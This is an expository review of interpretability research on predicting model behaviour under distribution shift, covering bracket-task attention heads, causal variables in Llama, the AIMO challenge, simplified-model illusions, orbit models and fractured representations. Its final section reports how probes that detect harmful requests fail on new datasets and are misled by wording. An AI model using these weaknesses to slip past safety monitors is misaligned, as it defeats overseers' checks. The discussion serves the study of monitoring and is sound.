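Models with violation-detecting heads got worse, as expected, but those with sign-matching heads got better. Although both types of head correlated with following the nesting rule to a similar degree, only violation-detecting heads seemed to support it, while sign-matching heads interfered with it. The pattern held, though more weakly, when the researchers changed one head at a time. It also held when they replaced each head's attention with its average over the new strings.

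A network can apply the nesting rule better without its specialised attention. Earlier theoretical work had shown that a transformer can check brackets with completely uniform attention, and the sign-matching heads may get in the way. On new strings they draw information from the positions that obey the nesting rule, which could hide the evidence that the string breaks it. Li and colleagues suggest that these heads may be a side effect of learning the rule, or that they work on familiar strings and malfunction on new ones. They don't think the heads are left over from early training, because the heads are more common in models with weight decay.

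The finding is less surprising than it first appears because Li and colleagues classified heads in two different ways. They used behaviour on familiar strings for the forecast, but behaviour on the new strings for the main ablation result. An appendix reports ablations of heads classified on familiar strings, and removing either type tended to lower nesting accuracy. The results probably differ because some heads change type between the two sets. The heads that could be identified in advance therefore generally helped the model follow the rule they predicted. The heads that interfered with the rule also correlated with following it across the population, but identifying them required the new strings.

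Comparing familiar and new strings shows more clearly how causal tests can mislead. Making attention uniform lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, and the effects on familiar and new strings correlated at just 0.24. Someone who ran the ablation only on familiar strings would have concluded that these attention patterns hardly matter, although they matter a good deal on new strings. Li and colleagues suggest that the models have backup mechanisms that compensate on familiar strings but are unreliable on others. They conclude that an ablation with no effect is weak evidence against a proposed mechanism.

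In the question-forming models, removing the predictive heads changed average accuracy on new sentences by less than one percentage point, and all 59 models kept perfect accuracy on familiar sentences. Li and colleagues therefore describe the reversal in the bracket models as proof that such a case can exist, not as a general result.

### Forecasting whether a single answer is right

Huang and colleagues studied a much larger model, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to predict whether each of its answers was correct. They used five tasks for which earlier research had found at least part of the mechanism. For each task, they changed the input in two ways that kept the task the same but lowered the model's accuracy.

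| Task | What the model has to do | Changes, with accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Give the name that appears only once in a sentence | Names in Chinese (98% → 83%), reworded question (98% → 71%) |
| Prices | Judge whether a price is between two bounds | Another currency symbol (96% → 91%), typing errors (96% → 80%) |
| Cities | Name a city's country | Another language (90% → 86%), different examples in the prompt (90% → 78%) |
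| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions on many subjects | Options labelled Alfa, Bravo and so on (65% → 60%), a misleading extra option (65% → 55%) |
| Harry Potter | Pretend not to know which book a passage comes from | Longer passage (97% → 96%), reworded request (97% → 92%) |

Both new methods start by using Distributed Alignment Search to locate a variable from a simple causal model of the task in the network. In the names task, the variable records whether the answer is the first or the second name.

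The first method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the variable from a test input has its usual effect in other contexts. Suppose the test sentence has two Chinese names and the model answers with the first. The analyst copies the variable's part of the representation into a familiar sentence that the model gets right, such as "Anna and Ben were working at the school. Anna decided to give a book to". The model normally answers Ben, but if the copied variable holds the value "first", the answer should switch to Anna. The analyst repeats the swap from the same test sentence into several familiar ones. The score is the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that change the answer as predicted. If nine of ten do, the score is 0.9, and the analyst forecasts that the model's answer to the test sentence is right. The assumption is that the model usually uses this variable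 to get familiar inputs right. If the variable has no clear value on a new input, the model probably reached its answer some other way and is more likely to be wrong.

Counterfactual simulation should have trouble when the model has a clear but wrong value. If the model confidently places a city in the wrong country, copying that country into other prompts will keep producing the same wrong answer, which will then get a high score. Huang and colleagues say that, for the names task, the expected value can also come from the test sentence instead of the model's answer. That would catch such mistakes, but an analyst who can work out the value from the sentence already knows the right answer and does not need a forecast.

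The second method, value probing, needs less compute because it doesn't run the model again for every swap. It trains a linear classifier on familiar inputs to predict the variable's value from the part of the representation that encodes it. The score for a new input is the probability of the most likely value. In the names task, a probability of 0.97 for "first" would suggest a correct answer, and 0.55 would suggest a possible error. Huang and colleagues expect low scores near the boundary between values and far outside the region of familiar inputs. The second expectation is doubtful because linear classifiers often give higher scores to points further from the boundary, however unfamiliar those points are.

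### What the causal variables predicted

For comparison, Huang and colleagues used the model's confidence, which is the probability it gave to the words of its answer. They also trained ordinary probes on right and wrong answers. The test sets contained equal numbers of each. The table shows one change for each task, with the best of several confidence scores.

| Change | Confidence | Probe on the last word of the prompt | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
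|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names in Chinese | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Another currency symbol | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Different city examples | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Misleading extra option (MMLU) | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Reworded Harry Potter request | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in 8 of the 10 changed settings, and its average AUC-ROC was 13.84 per cent higher than that of earlier methods. Value probing was less reliable and only occasionally competitive.

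The cities task shows most clearly how confidence became less useful for predicting errors when the model made more of them. The prompt gave two examples of cities and their countries, both from the same country, and then asked about a city in another country. With examples from Vietnam, the model was right 89 per cent of the time, and confidence predicted errors about as well as counterfactual simulation, both scoring up to 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72 per cent and the best confidence score fell to 0.74, but counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

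The results on MMLU were weaker. On ordinary questions, counterfactual simulation scored 0.79 and confidence scored 0.81. Huang and colleagues think this is because MMLU covers subjects from abstract algebra to international law, which have only the multiple-choice format in common. The only variable they could use was the position of the chosen option. A model may represent "option C" clearly after getting the algebra wrong, so the variable gives little evidence about whether C is right. Causal methods seem to need a good account of how the model does the task, which nobody has for most real tasks.

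Counterfactual simulation differs from the other methods in using both causal variables and swaps. Huang and colleagues also trained ordinary probes on both causal and other features, which makes it possible to assess the causal variables separately. Over the ten changed settings, these probes averaged 0.78 on the causal variables and 0.68 on the features that play no part in the simple model. This is good evidence that causal features tend to be more robust. But the other features were still quite useful, and in three settings they did slightly or clearly better.

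The comparison with a probe on the last word of the prompt is less informative for MMLU and Harry Potter. In both tasks, the causal variable is at the end of the prompt, so the two probes read nearly the same information and got nearly the same scores.

### Whether a predictive feature has to be causal

Huang and colleagues argue that only features a model uses to reach its answers can reliably predict its behaviour. The best argument for this is that other features can correlate with correct answers by coincidence in familiar data. For example, a feature might track a particular phrasing that the model handles well. If the phrasing changes, the feature may no longer predict whether the model answers correctly. A variable that the model uses to compute its answers is less likely to stop predicting them when the data changes.

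*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) similarly argues that attention patterns can match people's intuitions about language and correlate with a model's behaviour without causing that behaviour.

Li and colleagues reply that prediction and causal explanation are different goals. They give an example from genetics: red hair is linked to how people respond to painkillers. The link is useful to a doctor, although dyeing someone's hair would not change their response. Similarly, an attention head can indicate which rule a network learned without being the part that applies it. *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024) had already made this argument using the bracket task.

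Li and colleagues also argue that interventions are less trustworthy than they look. Gene editing with CRISPR can activate a gene that suppresses tumours, so researchers may unintentionally end up with cells in which that gene is defective and draw the wrong conclusions about cancer. Changing one part of a neural network may have similar side effects. They call their position instrumentalist, after the view in the philosophy of science that theories are meant to predict observations, not to describe hidden parts of the world.

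Much of the disagreement arises because the two teams predicted different things. Li and colleagues compared many models and asked which rule each would follow. Models that learn the nesting rule may tend to develop certain heads, so the presence of those heads can indicate the rule, whatever function the heads serve. But a model has the same heads for every input, so their presence can't show which of its answers are wrong. Huang and colleagues compared the answers of a single model, so they needed something that varies from one input to the next. A correlate that works across models might not work across one model's answers, and vice versa.

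The teams also used different causal tests. An ablation shows whether the model needs a component, while a swap shows whether the model uses the information stored in a particular place. A component with a backup would fail the first test but might pass the second. Removing the sign-matching heads does change the model's answers, but in the opposite direction from the one their correlation with nesting suggests.

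However, non-causal features can also be reliable. In the question-forming models, heads with no measurable effect on the answers helped to predict the rule. In the cities task, a probe on features outside the causal variable scored 0.84 on the changed examples, and confidence scored 0.74.

A causal role is also not enough to make a variable a good predictor. Huang and colleagues found that swapping some early-layer variables strongly affected the answer, but that these variables were poor predictors of whether the answer was correct. They suggest that the model computes these variables easily whether or not it gets the answer right. For example, a model that always identifies which name appears twice could still make mistakes at a later step.

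The causal approach is currently more practical for assessing one large model. It doesn't require hundreds of similar models whose behaviour on new data is already known, and counterfactual simulation doesn't need examples of wrong answers. But it needs a simple model of the task and many extra runs for each answer. Huang and colleagues did not try it on a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama because of the computation required. Correlations across models might be more useful during development, when a team trains many small versions of a model to find which training settings produce the rule it wants.

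Neither experiment compares the two approaches on the same problem. One could search the bracket models for a variable that records whether a string contains a violation, confirm it with swaps on familiar strings, and check whether it predicts the rule better than the hierarchical heads do. One could also test models trained with a different method or on different strings, to see whether the variable or the heads stop predicting the rule first.

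The approaches can also work together. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gurnee and colleagues as an example of a causal explanation that led to a successful prediction. Gurnee and colleagues used a model's attention patterns to design an input that should mislead it, much like a visual illusion. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models change during training, also recommends new kinds of data as a natural test of explanations. It warns that checking an explanation only on the data that produced it can give researchers an illusion of understanding.

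### From small tasks to olympiad problems

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested prediction on less controlled behaviour. It describes a system that looks for unexpected behaviour in language models and explains it by editing the prompt and observing the result. AI agents were then asked to predict the outcomes of these edits. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that had only read the transcript. This does not contradict Huang and colleagues, because the tools had no known causal model of a task to work from. But it suggests that access to a model's activations alone is not enough to improve on careful reading of what the model writes.

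Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, set up a competition on a harder version of this prediction task. They cite Li and Huang as earlier work with the same aim. AIMO is the AI Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest in which AI systems solve olympiad-level problems. In the challenge, entrants get a problem, a model that has solved it, and a type of change to the problem, and must predict whether the model will also solve the changed versions. A model counts as not robust if it gets most of them wrong.

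The organisers planned to use 180 problems, half of them unpublished, and at least eight models, which would give about 1,200 cases for training and 240 for testing. Mathematicians produce the changed versions by writing each problem as a template with a short program that computes the answer. In one geometry problem, the template replaces the three sides of a triangle with variables, and the program finds the answer in seven steps. Other changes rename the variables, reword the text, add irrelevant information or typos, or remove a premise so that the problem has no solution.

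In examples from Štefánik and colleagues, rewording one problem cut the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 100 to 60 per cent, and typing errors in another cut that of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from 60 to 30 per cent. Removing a premise cut the accuracy of the small model Qwen3-8B from 100 to 10 per cent. All the figures are multiples of ten, which suggests about ten attempts at each version. With so few attempts, chance could easily explain the fall from 60 to 30 per cent, but not the fall from 100 to 10.

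The organisers tried two simple methods on one model with 8 billion parameters:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| Probe on the last word of the problem | 58% (± 7.5) |
| Signs of confidence while the model reasons | 69% (± 10) |

The probe was barely better than guessing, even at its best layer. Confidence did better, although it often failed in Huang and colleagues' tests when the inputs changed. The two results are compatible because the methods here are applied while the model solves the original problem, and must predict its performance on versions it hasn't seen. The confidence signals also cover a long chain of reasoning, while the probe uses the model's state before the reasoning begins. Neither method uses a causal account of how the model solves the problem, and nobody has such an account for olympiad mathematics.

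The rules let entrants use any signal, including the probabilities a model assigns to its words, so a winning entry might not depend on interpretability. A method could also do well by recognising which model it is examining and giving that model's usual label, because the public examples cover all the types of model in the hidden test and some models are probably more robust than others on nearly every problem. A fair baseline would label models this way, and an entry would have to beat it to show that it can identify robust reasoning on a particular problem.

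The challenge's website, the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, describes a version in which this shortcut could be even easier. For each problem, this version pairs the highest-ranked model that passes every robustness check with the highest-ranked one that fails at least one, and entrants have to pick the robust model. If the same few models keep appearing in each role, entrants could pick correctly just by recognising them.

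Štefánik and colleagues planned to publish the final ranking on 1 December 2026, before a workshop on 11 or 12 December. As of 5 December, they do not appear to have published any results.

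## Structure that does not carry over to new data

Anyone who forecasts a model's behaviour from its internals assumes that a structure found on familiar inputs still describes the model on new ones. This assumption failed in the bracket models, where some attention heads changed type on new strings. It is also risky when analysts simplify a model before interpreting it, as they usually do, because the parts they discard may matter more on new data.

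### Descriptions that fit only familiar data

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this by turning simplified descriptions into working models. They trained small two-layer transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The models had to predict the type of each closing bracket, which must match the most recent bracket still open. Their accuracy was perfect on familiar arrangements of brackets, almost perfect on new ones, and about 75 per cent on deeper nesting.

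The first layer appears to work out how deeply each position is nested. An attention head in the second layer then looks for the most recent opening bracket at the current depth. To do so, it compares a vector for the current position, called a query, with a vector for each earlier position, called a key. Each vector has 32 numbers. Friedman and colleagues simplified this head in four steps:

1. Collect the keys and queries from 1,000 training strings.
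2. Find the few directions that account for most of the variation among them.
3. Replace every key and query with its projection onto these directions, which discards everything else.
4. Run the network with these replacements and count how often it predicts the same bracket as the original.

With only four directions, the simplified model agreed with the original nearly 100 per cent of the time on familiar arrangements, but much less often on new arrangements and deeper strings. With eight directions, it still did badly at depths of 11 and 12, where the original model did well. Clustering the keys and queries and replacing each one with the centre of its cluster produced a similar gap.

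The strongest directions seem to record whether the depth is odd or even, while the exact depth depends partly on weaker ones. Suppose a head can distinguish only odd depths from even ones, so it attends to the most recent opening bracket at an even depth. After `([{}`, the depth is 2 and that bracket is `[`, so the head correctly predicts `]`. After `([{<>}`, the depth and correct answer are the same, but the most recent opening bracket at an even depth is `<`, at depth 4, so the head wrongly predicts `>`. In the real models, the simplified head more often attended too far back, but it also tended to miss by an even number of positions.

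The comparison between familiar and new arrangements overstates the role of distribution shift. Long arrangements almost never repeat, so the familiar set contained only strings of up to 30 symbols, much shorter than most training strings. Friedman and colleagues also tested fresh strings from the same source as the training data and got nearly the same results as on long strings with new arrangements, so an ordinary held-out test would have revealed this failure.

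Their experiment on computer code provides better evidence that a description can fail specifically on new kinds of data. They trained four-layer transformers to predict the next character in Java programs and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified one attention head at a time by keeping only 16 of its 64 dimensions. On characters that the original model predicted correctly, the simplified models agreed with it more often in Java than in the other languages. The largest gap came from simplifying a head that helps copy words from earlier in a program. When the next character belonged to a repeated word, agreement was 75 per cent in Java and as low as 61 per cent in the other languages.

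Some shifts caused no gap. Simplified models did as well on more deeply nested Java as on ordinary Java. They also handled new uses of the verb "jump" in a task that turns short instructions into commands, probably because the original model represented "jump" much like the verbs it had already learned.

A simplification can also lead an inspector to overestimate the real model. When Friedman and colleagues made the bracket head attend only to its highest-scoring position, the simplified model matched the original on every test except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. This simplification doesn't depend on any sample of data, so a more varied sample wouldn't remove this difference.

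In most of these cases, the model's structure carried over to new data but the analyst's description of it did not. An inspector can check for this by running the simplified and original models on whatever unusual inputs are available. The inspector doesn't need to know the correct answers, because the check only compares the two models.

### Good predictions without the expected law

An analyst can also credit a model with a structure it never learned. A model that predicts the positions of planets almost perfectly may have learned the law of gravity, or it may have learned only the shapes of orbits. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, developed the inductive bias probe to tell these cases apart. A model's inductive bias is its tendency to learn some rules rather than others when several fit the data. The probe examines what the model learns from a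 small amount of new data, whereas an ordinary probe reads the model's activations.

The simplest example is a counter that starts at position 1 on a line of five positions. A network first learns to predict legal moves from sequences of "left", "right" and "stay". The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2, so a network that keeps track of the position should treat them alike. The probe has five steps:

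1. Give each position a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune the network on 100 sequences, each with the label of the position where it ends.
3. Record the labels that the network gives to other sequences.
4. Repeat this with new random labels, 100 times in all, starting from the original network each time.
5. Compare the network's labels for pairs of sequences.

The comparison gives two scores:

respecting state = P(same label | same position)

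distinguishing state = 1 − P(same label | different positions)

Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer that always chose a legal move scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

The orbit model was a transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect (R² above 0.9999). Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model on small sets of numbers calculated from the Newtonian state, which consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They compared it with an oracle, a simple model that received the state directly. The orbit model's outputs were often similar for very different states and different for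 very similar ones.

They also fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the gravitational force between a planet and its star, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, and r is the distance between them. A program then searched for a formula that fitted the model's predictions. On five samples it found five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same program recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions every time.

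This is good evidence that the model did not use Newton's law, but weaker evidence for Vafa and colleagues' further claim that it behaves as if it has a different law for each sample. They fine-tuned the model once and fitted formulas to different random samples of its predictions. If those predictions follow no simple law, the fitting program may return a different poor approximation for each sample.

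Vafa and colleagues also gave three commercial language models from 2025 a planet's positions at 450 points in time and the force at ten of those points, without saying that the numbers were forces. The models mostly estimated the other forces poorly. Such models can state Newton's law, so they probably failed to recognise that it applied.

### Whether the probe's scores forecast performance

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to networks that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello, where the state is the arrangement of the pieces. For comparison, they used networks with random weights. The last column in the table shows accuracy on the new task of judging which player has more pieces.

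| Transformer | Respecting state | Distinguishing state | Accuracy on new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.71 | 0.84 | 75% |
| Trained on Othello games | 0.70 | 0.62 | 96% |

Training on games made the transformer much better at the new task, although one score stayed the same and the other fell. The transformer had therefore learned something useful about the board that the scores did not reflect.

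The second score may have fallen because different boards can allow the same legal moves, and a network trained only to predict moves gains little by separating them. Among pairs of different boards, the trained transformer scored 0.46 when the legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed.

Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better scores do better on three new tasks about the board, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97, but they give these correlations without signs. Calculating the correlations with accuracy from the published scores gives about the same sizes, but all three are negative (−0.48, −0.65 and −0.96), so networks with a higher combined score tended to be less accurate on the new tasks. One network with random weights has an extreme combined score that strongly affects these figures, so they don't show that the probe's scores are generally misleading. The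 probe can show that a model doesn't extrapolate according to a particular theory, but there is no good evidence yet that its scores predict performance on other tasks.

### Why the orbit model missed Newton's law

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the model received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random starting vector, so the model had to learn which bins were neighbours. After training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates only roughly, with an R² of 0.86. Liu and colleagues argue that a model can't calculate the force without an accurate map of positions. But the model predicts the next position so accurately that it may hold a better map in non-linear form.

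They gave new transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise to the past positions during training so that the models learned to handle their own small errors. They then varied how many past positions a model could use, and trained linear probes to read the gravitational force and the shape of the orbit from the model's activations.

| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for orbit shape |
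|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

A model given 100 positions seems to fit an ellipse to the orbit, as Kepler did, and extend it. A model given only two can't fit an ellipse so easily and seems to calculate the force instead. The models given more positions made more accurate long-range predictions, so anyone choosing by accuracy would not have picked the model with the clearest representation of force.

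This shows that a transformer can represent the force, but it doesn't fully answer Vafa and colleagues. All the orbits in this experiment had the same gravitational strength, so the models did not have to learn how force depends on mass. The probes show only that the force is present in the models, and Liu and colleagues did not run the inductive bias probe on them. They speculate that a model that has learned Newton's law would generalise better to situations unlike its training data. A comet that passes a star once and never returns would be a good test, because it follows the same law but its path is not an ellipse.

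### The same image from two different networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that give the same output for every possible input, whereas Kepler's and Newton's methods give different answers for some inputs. Each network draws one image by taking each pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and returning the pixel's colour. Because each input corresponds to a pixel, each neuron's activations can also be displayed as an image.

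The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where users bred images by repeatedly choosing favourites from a set of 15. The site made small random changes to the networks behind the chosen images, sometimes adding neurons or connections. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues then trained a second network, with the same layout but random starting weights, to draw the same skull by gradient descent, and the two pictures look identical.

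The networks were very different internally. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the layers were an irregular patchwork, and symmetry appeared only in the output. Changing one weight in the evolved network could make the skull open its mouth or wink, while changing one in the trained network distorted the whole picture.

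Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured because the network draws the two sides of the skull separately instead of reusing one description, and entangled because features that should vary independently affect one another. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the problem in causal terms: two representations can be equivalent on ordinary observations and still respond differently to interventions.

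Some networks store features in combinations of neurons, so the trained network may contain the same clean features in that form. Kumar and colleagues looked at other combinations and changed the weights in random directions, and the disorder remained. They found the same contrast with two other Picbreeder images and with a more common type of neuron.

"Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning" conjectures that fractured representations harm generalisation where training data is sparse. If a model learns to count bricks and apples by separate methods, improving one will not help with the other, and both may fail on an unfamiliar object. This is plausible, but the paper's experiment with an image of a skull can't test it, because the network was trained on every pixel and had no new inputs to generalise to.

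The evolved network also had an advantage in the test that changed its weights. Picbreeder's users chose among images produced by small random changes, so networks in which such changes gave attractive results were more likely to have descendants. Gradient descent trained the other network only to match one picture. A fairer test of generalisation would be to widen the left eye in the target image, fine-tune both networks on the left half alone, and check whether the right eye also widens.

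### Whether large models are fractured too

Kumar and colleagues tested large models on only a few prompts, trying each one three times. OpenAI's GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers every time, but failed every time with chickens, ducks and geese. An image generator released in 2025 could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's. These failures suggest that the models did not apply one general method, but they don't show what happened inside them. For example, the image generator might have a general method for adding thumbs and still draw apes' hands badly.

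They also cite stronger evidence from studies of models' internals. One study found that a network trained on Othello updated the board using many narrow rules, such as one that applies only when a particular move has just occurred and two particular squares are occupied. Other studies found that language models do arithmetic partly with rules of thumb that apply to limited ranges of numbers.

The skull may also not be typical. A network that draws one picture gains nothing from reusing its parts, while a large model has to handle many related tasks with a limited number of weights. The networks that learned modular addition did develop a single general method under gradient descent, although they needed weight decay or something similar. GPT-4 no longer made GPT-3's mistake with animals. Kumar and colleagues accept that more data might unify a model's methods, but reply that a model could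 also give better answers by covering more cases separately. They suggest training one network on many skulls to see whether it starts to represent their symmetry.

So far, the skull example shows that a network can produce perfect outputs even when its internals are disorganised, at least if the network is tiny. It doesn't show how common this is in large models or how much it harms their performance on new data.

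### Probes that miss new harmful requests

Large language models do provide clear evidence of a different failure, in which a probe appears to read a safety-related concept but stops working on another dataset. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful requests from harmless ones using a model's activations at the last word of the prompt. The harmless examples came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTails or Forbidden Questions. They tested the probes on three new datasets, one harmless (Dolly) and two harmful (HarmBench and AdvBench). The table shows the share of prompts the probes labelled correctly in two of the seven models.

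| Model and harmful training data | Familiar data | Dolly | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, BeaverTails | 99.5% | 86% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Forbidden Questions | 99.4% | 94% | 8% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BeaverTails | 99.6% | 86% | 13% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Forbidden Questions | 99.4% | 95% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Across all seven models, the probes detected between 0 and 43 per cent of the new harmful requests. Probes on earlier layers had the same problem, as did more flexible classifiers. The worst probes classified almost all new inputs as harmless, which explains their good results on Dolly.

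The format of the prompts may explain much of this. Forbidden Questions consists of questions, while Alpaca consists mostly of instructions. A probe that only separated questions from instructions could do very well on this training data, but it would label harmful instructions, such as those in AdvBench, as harmless.

Wang and colleagues tested the influence of wording more directly. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original requests labelled only 8 to 37 per cent of the altered ones harmless. When GPT-4o also paraphrased the altered requests, the figure rose to between 83 and 100 per cent, though this may be partly because paraphrasing removed odd phrases the substitutions introduced. Individual alarming words also misled the probes, which wrongly labelled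 as harmful 40 to 80 per cent of harmless questions containing them, such as how to "kill" a computer process.

A classifier that counted words and short phrases, with no access to the model's activations, also scored between 84 and 100 per cent on familiar data. So a high score on these datasets doesn't require any understanding of harm, though this doesn't prove that the probes relied on the same words. Lee and colleagues describe an older example from tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Models could often give the right answer after seeing only one of the two sentences.

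The language models seem to have a broader concept of harm than the probes found. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether requests were safe, the models classified at least 96 per cent of HarmBench and AdvBench correctly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the probes, not in the models' understanding.

That is probably right for the models as a whole, but the concept may not have been in the activations that the probes read. A model may work out whether a request is harmful only when instructed to. Wang and colleagues also plotted the activations along the directions in which they vary most. Harmful requests lay close to their harmless counterparts with the same structure, while requests from other datasets formed separate groups. This is consistent with wording dominating the activations, but harmfulness could still lie along a direction with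 less variation that the plot leaves out, as exact depth does in the bracket models.

Researchers could find out by training probes on pairs of requests that differ only in the harmful part, then testing them on entirely different datasets. They could do this once with the plain requests and once after a prompt that asks the model to judge them. If only the second probe worked on the new datasets, the model would have the concept but not compute it by default. If the first did too, the original probes had learned from badly matched examples. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) concerns how to make probes for malicious inputs generalise to realistic conditions.
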